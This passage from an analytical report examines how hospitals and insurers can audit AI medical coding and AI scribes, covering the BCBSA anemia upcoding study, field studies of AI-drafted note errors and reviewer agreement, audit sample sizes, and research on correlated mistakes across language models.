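| 10% | 13.4% | 56% | 16% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 40% | 0% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 22% | 0% |
| All | 17.0% | 20% | – |

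When a tenth of hospitals use the tool, more than half of those hospitals are high outliers, and an investigator who looked for a common factor might well find the tool. Once nine-tenths use it, there are nine times as many false diagnoses, but only 22 percent of the hospitals using it are high outliers, close to the 20 percent that CMS would flag anyway. Peer comparison is therefore most likely to catch a shared fault early in a product's spread.

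If a tool is popular in only one state, CMS's limit for that state will rise with its hospitals' rates, but the national limit will barely move. This is another reason to look at the national comparison first.

Many AI errors would not affect these percentages. A wrong drug allergy in a note usually doesn't change the payment category, so a hospital could have hundreds of these errors and still have an unremarkable PEPPER.

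### Other standards of comparison

A hospital can compare its billing with its own past, since PEPPER displays up to 12 quarters. Large, sudden changes are easy to see. In the Brundage Group example, the increase of nearly 16 percentage points was about four times its standard error. Smaller changes take longer to confirm. If a hospital with 300 relevant stays a quarter goes from 10 to 14 percent, the standard error of the difference between one quarter and the next is about 2.6 points, so the change could plausibly be chance. With a full year of data on each side, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

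Even when a change in the billing data is real, an auditor still has to find its cause. TMF Health Quality Institute mentions changes in admitting or billing procedures, staff turnover and new services as possible causes. A hospital may install a coding tool in the same quarter that it opens a cardiac unit, so either could explain the change.

Another option is to fix the limit at its level before hospitals adopted AI. In the example, 60 percent of hospitals would exceed the old limit of 13 percent after the tool spread, compared with 20 percent before, and auditors would easily notice the increase. But the share could also rise because patients became sicker or Medicare changed its coding rules, and the baseline becomes less relevant every year. An auditor would have to adjust it for known changes, and hospitals and insurers would probably disagree about the adjustments.

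Both methods detect a change in coding but don't establish whether the new codes are right. To check the codes, an auditor needs evidence that the coding tool didn't produce. For example, if many more patients really have a condition that usually requires a particular treatment, the number of treatments should also rise.

### The anemia study

Blue Health Intelligence used treatments in this way in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, March 2026). Blue Health Intelligence is the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members are the health insurers that operate under those two names. The study analyzed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members.

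They first calculated the share of stays coded as complex, meaning with a CC or MCC, among stays in DRGs with more than one payment tier. This share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals. The first group's average stayed below the others' until the last quarter of 2023, so ranking hospitals by the level of this share, as PEPPER does, would have been slow to identify the first group.

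The researchers then looked at childbirth, where diagnoses of acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, had become much more common. Treatment often involves a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. They separated hospitals where the share of maternity admissions with this code had grown by at least 30 percent from those where it had grown less or fallen.

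| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The large growth in the first row is expected, since the researchers chose these hospitals for their growth, so the transfusion rates are more informative. In the fast-growing hospitals, the number of transfusions per 100 anemia codes fell from about 20 to about 10. In the other hospitals, it fell from about 14 to about 13.

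These figures also suggest that the fast-growing hospitals used to under-record anemia. In 2022 they coded it half as often as the others, although they gave nearly three-quarters as many transfusions. If in 2025 they had coded anemia as often per transfusion as the others did, their rate would have been about 9 percent instead of 12.3. By this rough standard, around 5 points of the 8.3-point increase could be catching up, leaving a little over 3 points unexplained. The calculation assumes that the other hospitals code correctly, and rounding in the transfusion rates could move the 9 percent by nearly a point either way.

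Transfusion is an imperfect test because doctors treat milder anemia with iron or monitor it. A tool that correctly found more mild cases would also reduce the number of transfusions per code.

### The chart audit

One Blue Cross plan also checked charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the system's use of the anemia code in maternity admissions rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. The plan audited the cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

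This is the strongest evidence in the study that many of the codes were wrong, because it comes from comparing them with the patients' records. It covers one system, which the plan had chosen for its extreme billing, so it is weak evidence about hospitals in general. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the plan reviewed, how it selected them or which criteria it applied. Without the number of charts and the selection method, nobody can calculate confidence limits for the 20 percent figure.

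The audit also lacks a baseline from before the increase. If the charts were representative, the share of maternity patients who truly had the condition in 2024 was under 4.7 percent (20 percent of 23.5). The system may therefore have missed some real cases in 2022, when it coded only 2.9 percent. Most of its anemia codes may also have been unsupported already that year. Reviewing a random sample of maternity charts from each year, including those without the code, would have answered both questions.

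### From one diagnosis to billions of dollars

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the additional anemia codes increased spending on maternity admissions by $22 million over the period they analyzed, though the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's (BCBSA) own summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same amount for one year. In March, the association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* put the national cost that "may be tied" to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

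The study estimates the cost of more complex coding by comparing actual inpatient spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had not changed since 2022–2023. Suppose a complex stay costs $15,000 and a simple one $10,000. If the complex share rises from 50 to 55 of every 100 stays, the estimated cost is 5 × $5,000, or $25,000. The estimate is the same whether the five patients were sicker or the hospital only described them differently. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding without more care, but the only treatment they compare with diagnoses is transfusion in maternity patients. The anemia result is a reason to suspect other codes, but it can't establish how much of the total increase was unjustified.

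BCBSA published a second analysis in September. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), an article from an AI news site, reports an estimated $942 million in additional costs for the association's member companies from 2023 to 2025. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after major bowel surgery, that moved claims into higher-paying categories. The March and September figures cover different payers and periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

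BCBSA argued that such diagnoses suit AI tools because they "may be derived from single laboratory values". TMF's 2017 guide warned human coders not to code a complication from a laboratory result until a physician had decided whether the result was clinically significant. Software that searches every chart for low values could plausibly suggest the diagnosis thousands of times, and a busy doctor might approve it without much thought.

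Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said of the additional codes that there "may be an element of correct coding," but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the patient's condition justifies, was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge.

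### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the accusations unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) attributes more complex coding to an aging population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care, which leaves hospitals with sicker inpatients. Hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick their patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. The AHA also says that changes in coding guidelines have led hospitals to report more specific and more serious diagnoses. Bot Mutiny reports that the AHA told CNBC the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools' effects.

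These explanations fit the slow rise at most hospitals better than the fast rise at a few. Aging can't explain why anemia codes tripled among women giving birth in one group of hospitals and barely changed in another. National coding guidelines can't explain it either, unless some hospitals had been much slower to follow them. But the AHA's points weaken the large spending estimates, because the case-mix method would count a real increase in illness as a coding effect. The case-mix index is not fully independent evidence either, since it depends on the DRGs that hospitals bill. More aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

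The AHA also accuses insurers of describing their members as sicker when Medicare pays the insurers and healthier when hospitals bill them. It cites a 2025 finding by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. This is a reason to be careful with insurers' estimates, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular patient had anemia.

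*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies selling the tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation, and that these companies blame the billing system. The low starting rate at the fast-growing hospitals is some evidence for under-documentation. The chart audit is evidence against it as the main explanation at one system, because more than 80 percent of the reviewed cases there failed the criteria. According to the study, one vendor advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding product. A hospital could get such a return by recording diagnoses it used to miss or by adding ones its patients never had.

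### What claims leave out about the cause

A claim has diagnosis and procedure codes but doesn't record whether a person or a program suggested them. Wennberg and colleagues infer a role for AI from the timing and concentration of the increases, hospital surveys, and company announcements. They don't compare each hospital's coding before and after it installed a tool, and they say their study does not determine providers' intent in specific situations.

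The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because earlier research cited in the study found the same upward trend in Medicare inpatient billing from 2014 to 2019, when human coders did most of this work. Adoption alone doesn't explain the concentration either. In a 2024 federal survey that the study cites, nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI. If that share also applied to the hospitals in the study, at least two-thirds of the users would have been outside the fastest-growing tenth. The difference might be which product a hospital bought, how it configured the product, or whether managers were pressing for more revenue with or without AI.

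Researchers could get much closer to the cause if they knew when each hospital started using each tool. They could then check whether a hospital's coding changed soon after it installed a tool, and compare that with any change at hospitals that had not yet installed it. This would work even for a fault that eventually reached every hospital, as long as they adopted the tool at different times.

A hospital knows when it installed its own coding tools and can run the test on a smaller scale. Suppose it turns on a tool in half of its maternity wards, chosen at random. If anemia codes rise from 4 to 12 percent of admissions in those wards and from 4 to 5 percent in the others, the tool probably accounts for about 7 percentage points of the increase. Reviewers could then check a random sample of charts from both groups against the patients' blood results and treatment to see how many of the additional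 diagnoses were real.

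## Field studies of AI-written notes and codes, and of the people who check them

A hospital that reviews its own charts needs to know roughly how many errors to expect. Published studies have found errors in anywhere from about 5 percent of AI-drafted notes to nearly all of them, depending largely on what the researchers counted as an error and who did the counting. Researchers have studied billing codes much less. GAO found few independent accuracy studies, and the closest published equivalent may be an audit of a model that sorts pathology reports for a cancer registry.

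### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes the pilot's standard safety review. The health system asked each physician to evaluate 20 of their own drafts, 10 on each of two days. Most evaluated fewer. Together, the physicians evaluated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit.

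The form asked about four kinds of error. For each one they found, physicians rated the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

| Error in the draft | Notes | Notes rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
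| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased wording or selection | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

In one of the serious cases, the draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan.

These reviewers had been in the room, so they could recognize an invented examination without a recording. But a physician who tends to overlook a certain kind of error when signing notes would probably overlook it on the form too. Physicians also judged what was "left out" against what they would normally have written, so a terse writer would report fewer omissions than a thorough one. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians also audited randomly chosen notes of their own and found inventions and omissions infrequent.

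The 356 notes at UC Davis were not a probability sample, because volunteers decided how many to review. If they had been a simple random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for serious errors would be about 3 to 8 percent. But each physician reviewed about a dozen notes, and if the correlation between one physician's notes were 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2 to 9 percent. Taylor doesn't give error rates by physician, so readers can't work out the actual correlation.

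These figures describe drafts, and physicians may have corrected the errors before signing. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians signed 14.9 percent of them without changing a word. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the reviewed ones, about 0.8 percent of all notes would have entered the chart unedited with a serious error. The true figure may be lower, since physicians have less reason to edit a good draft. Errors can also survive in edited notes, which this estimate doesn't count.

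The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of their drafts a perfect score, yet in the notes with editing data they changed a median of 34 percent of the words, compared with 8 percent in family practice. They may have rewritten accurate drafts for style, or rated the drafts leniently.

### Comments and edits from everyday use

At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians could comment on each draft inside the AI scribe's app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians commented on the drafts from only 467 of them, or 0.93 percent. The researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, and 72 of the remaining 390 comments were about medication problems, such as misspelled names and wrong doses.

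A hospital that took 0.93 percent as its error rate would greatly underestimate its errors. When the UC Davis health system asked physicians to check particular drafts, they reported a problem in 32 percent. In San Francisco, 415 of 470 physicians never commented, while one submitted 151 comments. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to have come mainly from one specialist. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signs that problems exist and draw no conclusion about how common the problems are.

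*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine, covering 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and two vendors. Clinicians changed information about tests and procedures in 40 percent of the edited passages, symptoms in 30 percent, medications in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so these percentages don't show how many drafts were wrong. Some edits were stylistic, such as replacing "pain" with "myalgia", and errors that clinicians missed don't appear as edits.

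### Three scribes on the same consultations

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors seeing actors who played patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. None came from live care, so the researchers had a complete transcript to compare with every note.

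AI models did most of the reviewing. One model searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of failure, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and set aside the less important ones. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all the notes. Since several searches could find the same error, Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

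About a third of the findings were things the scribe got wrong, 29 percent were things it added, and 23 percent were things it left out. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Some other failures, such as invented names, sexes and dates, would be less likely in a hospital, where the scribe may have access to the patient's record. Without those inventions, the rate falls from 31.3 to 24.8 percent of notes.

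The researchers had originally told the reviewers to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to. They then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and asked one of the models to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
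| Second model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The scribes' notes were the same in all four rows. The difference between one vendor's 28 percent and a competitor's 55 percent could therefore come from the reviewers rather than the scribes. NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for calculating one.

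Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. They upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, which suggests that the strict count includes few false alarms. They also judged all 13 of the seemingly important findings that the models had rejected to be genuine. Their standard may have been closer to the lenient one, or they may have tended to accept anything presented to them as a possible error. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though the study used none of its commercial products.

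The reviewing standard also affects the mix of errors. Omissions made up 23 percent of errors in Fox and colleagues' study, compared with 54 to 86 percent in the earlier human reviews they cite. The 86 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from a 2024 study in which Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a scribe product. Results are much closer when counted by note. In Fox and colleagues' study, 15.4 percent of notes had a confirmed omission, compared with 18 percent at UC Davis.

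### How clinicians' own notes compare

The Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes AI had written, gave the AI notes consistently lower quality scores, according to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication. Five visits is a very small sample, even with 30 raters. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. With only two accented visits, the study could hardly separate the effect of an accent from the effects of other differences between visits.

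Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that reported hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. By that measure, using the AI scribe would raise the share of notes with hallucinations by 11 percentage points.

A human baseline is especially important for judging omissions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented procedure. Six physicians also wrote notes by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for the cases with omissions, the physician left out the same item as the AI, so most of the omitted items probably mattered little.

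### A blinded audit at a cancer registry

For classification tasks, which are closer to assigning codes, *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) proposed using the equivalence trial, a design from medical research. An ordinary statistical test starts from the assumption that the model and human experts perform equally well, so an auditor with a small sample may miss a real difference. An equivalence trial starts from the assumption that they differ by at least some margin δ. The model passes only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ, which is harder to achieve with a small sample.

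The number of records to review depends on the margin and on the experts' expected accuracy, p:

N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / δ)² × p × (1 − p)

Gondara and colleagues expected experts to be 98 percent accurate and chose a margin of 2 percentage points. With a 5 percent significance level and 97.5 percent power (the chance of passing a model that really is equivalent), z₁ and z₂ are both 1.96:

N = 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506

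A margin of 1 point would require about 6,000 records.

They used the method at the British Columbia Cancer Registry. Rule-based software there flags about 127,000 pathology reports a year as describing reportable tumors, meaning tumors that belong in the registry. About 38,000 of these reports are false alarms, and the registry trained a language model to remove them. In tests before deployment, the model correctly classified 98 percent of the reports of reportable tumors and 90 percent of the others. For the audit, experts had one minute to classify each report in a random sample of flagged reports, without seeing how any software had classified it. The model's accuracy was 85 percent for reportable tumors and 70 percent for the others. With 85 percent accuracy, it would wrongly reject about 13,000 reports of reportable tumors a year.

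Gondara and colleagues traced the failure partly to the training data and partly to an overcomplicated model. They had tried to cover every kind of non-reportable tumor, which gave the model too many examples of unusual ones. They then trained a simpler model on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and it passed a second audit.

This audit shows what a random sample from real work can add to a vendor's or developer's test results. It could have been much smaller. Suppose the registry had checked 100 reportable tumors and failed the model if it got six or more wrong. A model with 85 percent accuracy would fail more than 99 percent of the time, and one with 98 percent accuracy would fail less than 2 percent of the time.

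The design has two weaknesses that matter more when differences are smaller. The experts' decisions serve as the correct answers, but the formula assumes that experts are wrong 2 percent of the time. A perfect model would then disagree with them on 2 percent of reports, which is the whole margin. To tell the model's mistakes from the experts', the registry would need a second expert to read at least the reports on which the model and the experts disagree. The formula is also meant for two separate groups of records, but the experts and the model read the same reports. A formula for paired results, based on how often the two disagree, would be more suitable.

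The sampling frame includes only reports that the older software flagged. If that software misses a cancer, the report never reaches the experts or the model, so the audit can't find the mistake.

The margin is the main problem for rare errors, because two percent of 127,000 reports a year is 2,540 reports. A fault that affected one report in 1,000 would have a 78 percent chance of appearing in the sample of 1,506, but it would change the model's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the model could still pass. An auditor who cared about that fault would need a separate rule for it, such as investigating every instance.

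The registry spreads the work out by dividing the sample into twelve monthly parts of about 126 reports. A collapse like the first one would be obvious within a month, with around 19 errors instead of two or three if all the reports described reportable tumors. A fall in accuracy from 98 to 96 percent would add only two or three errors a month, which could easily be chance. The combined twelve months give a more precise figure, provided the registry kept the same model all year.

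### Which errors occur together

As the previous sections showed, an audit that samples by clinician or by month can be unreliable when errors share a cause. Researchers have found several shared causes of error in AI scribes, mostly in simulations.

In the study by Fox and colleagues, errors differed most clearly by product. One scribe repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. These 53 findings came from 22 consultations and both of the scribe's templates, which suggests that the product's note format was the cause. The other two scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient, producing 42 findings from 10 consultations. An auditor could check all telephone visits for this fault without sampling. The researchers could not estimate the share of telephone visits affected because they had no reliable record of which consultations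 were remote.

Their confidence intervals also allow a rough estimate of how much a difficult consultation affects every scribe. The interval that accounts for notes sharing a consultation is about 12 percent wider than the one that treats them as independent. That implies a design effect of about 1.25 and, with four notes per consultation, a correlation of about 0.08 between them. If one note has a confirmed error, the chance that another note on the same consultation has one rises from 31 to about 37 percent. This effect is modest, but it covers errors of any kind, and particular kinds may be much more strongly correlated.

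Some errors are tied to particular words. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and audio got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories. All eight wrong medication names involved lercanidipine or products that combine two drugs. A patient who takes one of these would face a much higher risk of error than the average of 2 percent suggests. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that in a Dutch cardiology clinic, the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care".

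One apparent cause can also account for most of the poor ratings in a study. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI summaries. They gave 35 ratings of 1 or 2 for correctness, and 26 of these were for summaries that seemed to have the wrong date relative to the operation.

Interpreters are also a plausible source of clustered errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used scripted encounters in English and Spanish with deliberate interpreter mistakes. More than half of the mistakes appeared in the notes of two vendors' scribes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient carried over more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician. The study doesn't show how often interpreters make such mistakes in real visits, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for interpreted visits.

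The evidence on whether speakers' voices cause errors is mixed. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper and colleagues found that patients' accents and personalities had no significant effect on the total number of errors in simulated visits. The effects of speech impairments were less consistent. According to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade summary of the study, recognition was good for cleft palate but much weaker for phonological impairment, in which a person uses the wrong speech sounds. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, however, clinicians blamed some errors on accents, unclear audio and other people in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. The simulations may have lacked the noise and interruptions that make an accent harder to understand, or the clinicians may have guessed the wrong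 cause.

The effect of specialty on AI-written notes remains largely unmeasured. Taylor describes quality as similar across specialties, but the UC Davis sample included only 4 notes from obstetrics and gynecology, 11 from dermatology and 18 from pediatrics. At UC Irvine, medication changes appeared in 32 percent of edited passages for one vendor and 22 percent for the other. The first vendor's sample had 20 rheumatology notes and 1 orthopedic surgery note, while the second vendor's had 2 rheumatology notes and 14 orthopedic surgery notes, so the difference could come from the mix of specialties.

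None of these studies measured whether errors cluster by model version. Fox and colleagues collected notes in June and August 2026, but the vendors gave them no version numbers. The studies of scribes in everyday use also don't report the correlation between notes by the same clinician or from the same template, which an auditor needs to calculate a design effect. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of software that summarizes patients' charts, predicts similar results at other hospitals because the vendor supplies them all with the same standard prompt. This is sensible, but the study covered only one health system.

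### How far reviewers agree

An audit's error rate also depends on whether another reviewer would make the same decisions. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Gwet's AC1, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement on errors in AI notes is often poor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three urologists judged the flags raised by an AI auditor, using the same guidelines and transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. In a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement (AC1) was 0.24. Agreement was worse in a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, where two raters'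 quality scores for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

The eight researchers who classified clinicians' edits for Guo and colleagues agreed more closely, with an average kappa of 0.568. Their task was easier because they had to judge what an edit changed, not whether the draft was wrong. No study here had two billing coders independently code the same AI-drafted notes, so the level of agreement to expect in an audit of codes is unknown.

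Reviewing more notes doesn't reduce this kind of uncertainty. If one reviewer would find errors in 6 percent of notes and another in 12 percent, a sample of 10,000 will give a very precise estimate of each reviewer's rate, but the rates will remain just as far apart. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests treating factual and judgment questions differently. Reviewers can settle a disagreement about whether a note preserved an instruction to seek emergency care, because that question has a right answer. There may be no right answer to whether a note is complete enough, so an auditor should report the disagreement. Whether the heart examination in earlier examples was invented is a factual question, at least when there is good evidence of what happened in the room.

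High agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, and a reviewer misses all 5 and wrongly flags 5 safe ones. The reviewer still classifies 90 percent of the notes correctly, despite finding none of the unsafe ones.

### What reviewers miss

The most worrying figures on missed errors come from a second study by Bergman and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor of the scribe they evaluated. According to Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2 percent of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. Some of the reviewer's extra findings may have been false alarms or trivial, but it is hard to say how many because clinicians agree poorly about such errors.

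The emergency department study checked whether one known error in an AI draft reached the final note. The draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. One miss in six is compatible with a true miss rate from under 1 percent to 64 percent, so the result is weak evidence of how often physicians in general would catch such an error.

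Omissions are probably harder for reviewers to notice than inventions, as argued in the study of chart summaries. A reviewer can see an invented sentence on the page, but has to remember the visit or go through the source to notice a missing one. A hospital that relies on doctors' corrections to monitor its scribe will therefore tend to undercount omissions.

### Whether people check less when errors are rare

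People may also check a scribe's work less carefully if the scribe seldom makes mistakes. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a British regulator's workshop described this risk, but the delegates were only giving their opinion. None of the studies of medical records described here varied the error rate to test whether human reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The closest experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), used AI reviewers and business figures. A language model checked AI-written drafts that might contain one wrong number, such as a figure for the wrong company, and could look up figures in the source. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. In another test, where 30 percent of the drafts had an error, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when told the rate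 was 3 percent than when told the true rate.

The result shows that a reviewer who expects few errors may check less and so catch fewer. It can't show how large the effect would be for a doctor reading a clinical note, or for one who learns the error rate from experience instead of from instructions.

If people do behave this way, an audit could exaggerate improvement. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of faulty notes when 10 percent of notes are faulty, but only 50 percent when 1 percent are. If the scribe improves from the first rate to the second, the measured error rate falls sixteenfold, from 8 percent to 0.5 percent, while the true rate falls tenfold. A hospital could test its own reviewers by adding notes with known errors to the sample.

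### What samples of this size can establish

A few hundred notes are enough to find common problems. If a scribe leaves out the diagnosis in 10 percent of notes, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one example. The next table gives the corresponding results for rare faults, using the sizes of the emergency department, UC Davis and cancer registry samples. It assumes simple random samples from a large frame and reviewers who miss no faults.

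| Records reviewed | 95% upper limit if none is faulty | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 356 | 0.8% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1,506 | 0.2% | 78% | 14% |

In the worst case implied by the vendor's comparison, reviewers catch only a quarter of the faults. If so, 1,506 reviews would find about as many faults as 377 perfect ones, and the chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 fault would fall from 78 to 31 percent.

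Comparing two products or versions also requires more notes than most of these studies had. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample the size of theirs, 115 notes, would not distinguish two products whose error rates differ by 10 percentage points. At UC Davis, 5.3 percent of drafts had a serious error. If an update raised that to 8 percent, a hospital would need to review about 1,300 notes each from before and after the update to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

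## Experiments on language models: shared mistakes and rare failures

Researchers can put thousands of questions to hundreds of language models because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers, whereas a hospital can realistically review only a few hundred notes. They have measured how often different models make the same mistake, which matters to a hospital that wants one model to check another's notes. They have also tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Nearly all of this work uses exam questions, forecasts or chat prompts, so its figures are weak evidence of error rates in clinical notes and billing codes.

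### The same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To isolate shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

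| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

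Models from the same company had a higher rate of matching errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the researchers knew how each model was built, a shared architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of matching errors was about 13 points higher than an average pair's. A hospital would want both its scribe and its checker to be accurate, but that would make their errors more likely to match. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

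In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably exaggerates how much the models' errors have in common, because if the human rated a resume too harshly, every model would seem to err in the same direction.

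*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasts, has a similar weakness. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Since the questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro therefore flagged the 27 percent of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Excluding these questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaks don't seem to explain the result, although the check would miss an answer that had leaked to only one or two of the models.

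The outcome itself explains much more. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. When an event happens, both errors are 1 lower than if it had not, so the errors still have a correlation of 0.86 (0.25 / 0.29). Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. All three are much older than the models on sale in late 2026.

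### Hard questions or similar models?

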